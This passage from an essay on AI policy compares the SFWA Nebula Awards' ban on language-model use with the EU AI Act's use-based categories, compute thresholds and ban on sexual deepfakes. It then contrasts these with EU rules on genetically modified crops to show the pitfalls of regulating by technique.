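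The problem is the phrase "at any point". Bernoff notes in *Moral panic over AI at the Nebula Awards* that AI is now part of Google Search, Microsoft Word and Grammarly. Suppose two novelists click the same "check spelling" button, but one has older software that follows fixed rules and the other has an update that uses a language model. Both accept a suggestion to add the same missing comma, and neither knows which kind of software made it. Read literally, the rule disqualifies only the novelist whose software uses a language model.

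SFWA's February 2026 guidance is more sensible than the rule. *Advocacy Corner* (2026) treats spellcheck, rules-based editing tools and database searches as generally acceptable. Having a model draft any text or rewrite a passage to change its tone is disqualifying. In practice, SFWA now judges software mainly by what it did to the story, although "rules-based" still refers to technique.

SFWA admits that it can't always tell whether an author used a model, and it relies on authors' good faith. Friedman (2025), in *Nebula Awards Prohibit LLM Use at Any Point During the Writing Process*, calls this "punitive transparency". An author who admits to using a chatbot for research risks disqualification, while one who had a chatbot write three chapters and denies it may stay on the ballot. Under the first version of the rule, an honest author would have lost some votes at most.

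Wang and Barocas wrote their conditions for governments, and the Nebula rule would fail the one about severe harm. But a prize needs less justification, since an author who can't win it may still publish and sell the book. The award exists to honor human writing, so SFWA cares directly about who wrote the story and isn't using "written by a language model" as a proxy for some other harm. Chess tournaments ban computer help for the same reason, even though a chess program that scores moves is an analytical tool, and people don't generally take the ban to mean that chess programs are bad.

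### How the European Union sorts AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and leaves most other tools alone. Lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models during negotiations, after it became clear from ChatGPT that a model might not be built for one particular use.

| Part of the Act | What usually brings a tool under it | Does generating content matter? |
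|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | a use, such as scraping faces for a database | only in the ban on sexual images |
| High-risk systems | a use, such as hiring or deciding on welfare | no |
| Disclosure | talking to people, making content, or reading emotions | yes, for some duties |
| General-purpose models | a wide range of tasks | in practice, yes |
| Models with "systemic risk" | very large general-purpose models | only indirectly |

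The European Commission uses the ability to generate content to help identify general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, it suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A large model that only forecasts the weather would normally not count as general-purpose.

For systemic risk, the Act as passed sets a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in training. A common rule of thumb is

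training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The larger version of Apertus, the public Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴, a little under the threshold. Doubling the training text would put the model over the threshold without making it twice as dangerous.

The threshold is quick to apply, and a company can work out in advance whether it will cross it. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, while the threshold stays fixed. The Act deals with this partly by making the threshold a presumption. A company can argue that its model is safe enough to be an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model to the list. This seems a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first.

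The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws now has until August 2028 to comply, longer than other high-risk systems. The amendment also added the ban on sexual images, which the Commission hadn't proposed, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version of the ban in 2026, after Grok posted its sexualized images on X.

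The AI Act's new ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers AI that "generates or manipulates" realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent.

These bans go beyond single-purpose undressing apps. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that they also cover a tool with other purposes if people could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if it has working safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

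This is close to the filter that Wang and Barocas suggested, and it meets their conditions better than New York's pause does. A lawsuit against whoever made an image often comes too late to stop it from spreading. The harm is severe and well documented, and the consent exception leaves adults free to make such images of themselves. The ban doesn't mention diffusion or any other technique, so a company can't escape it by building the same app differently.

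### What happened with crops

EU law on genetically modified crops shows what can go wrong when a rule depends on technique. Since 1990 the EU has required a safety assessment and official approval before anyone can plant a genetically modified crop. The rules apply if a laboratory has inserted a gene from another species into the plant. They exempt plants produced by older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random genetic changes in seeds and keep the plants that turn out well.

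Wang and Barocas report that seed companies responded by turning to mutagenesis, which may carry similar or even greater risks. They borrow the term "perverse innovations" from the legal scholar Dan Burk, who uses it for products designed to satisfy the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose. But breeders were using radiation decades before the law existed, so the law favored an old method rather than creating a new one.

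Seed companies could switch because both methods can give a crop the same trait, such as resistance to a weedkiller. Under a permanent version of New York's rule, makers of homework software could make a similar switch by replacing a chatbot with a large collection of stored answers. Makers of undressing apps could not, because their customers want a new image.

Europeans tended to judge genetic engineering by its use. Surveys from the 1990s onward repeatedly found much more support for medical ("red") biotechnology than for agricultural ("green") biotechnology. People with diabetes have injected insulin from genetically modified bacteria since the 1980s, and few Europeans have protested. Modified crops were made with much the same technique, but they grew in open fields, while the bacteria stayed in a factory. Patients could also see the benefit of the insulin, whereas many people suspected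 that the main gains from the crops would go to seed companies.

The crop law had a reasonable defense. When the EU wrote it, mutagenesis had a long safety record and inserting genes didn't, so technique was a fair proxy for how much people knew about the risks. Labels also let shoppers avoid modified food for reasons of their own. In 2018 the EU's top court applied the same reasoning to gene editing, which makes precise changes to a plant's own DNA, and refused to exempt it. Part of the court's argument was about scale, noting that newer methods could produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger numbers than the old ones.

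Many plant scientists replied that the ruling put small, precise changes under stricter rules than thousands of random ones. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a reform that treats gene-edited plants much like conventional ones if breeders could have produced the same changes without gene editing. But plants edited to tolerate weedkillers stay under the stricter rules. French farmers already grow weedkiller-tolerant sunflowers that breeders developed with chemicals, and those remain exempt.
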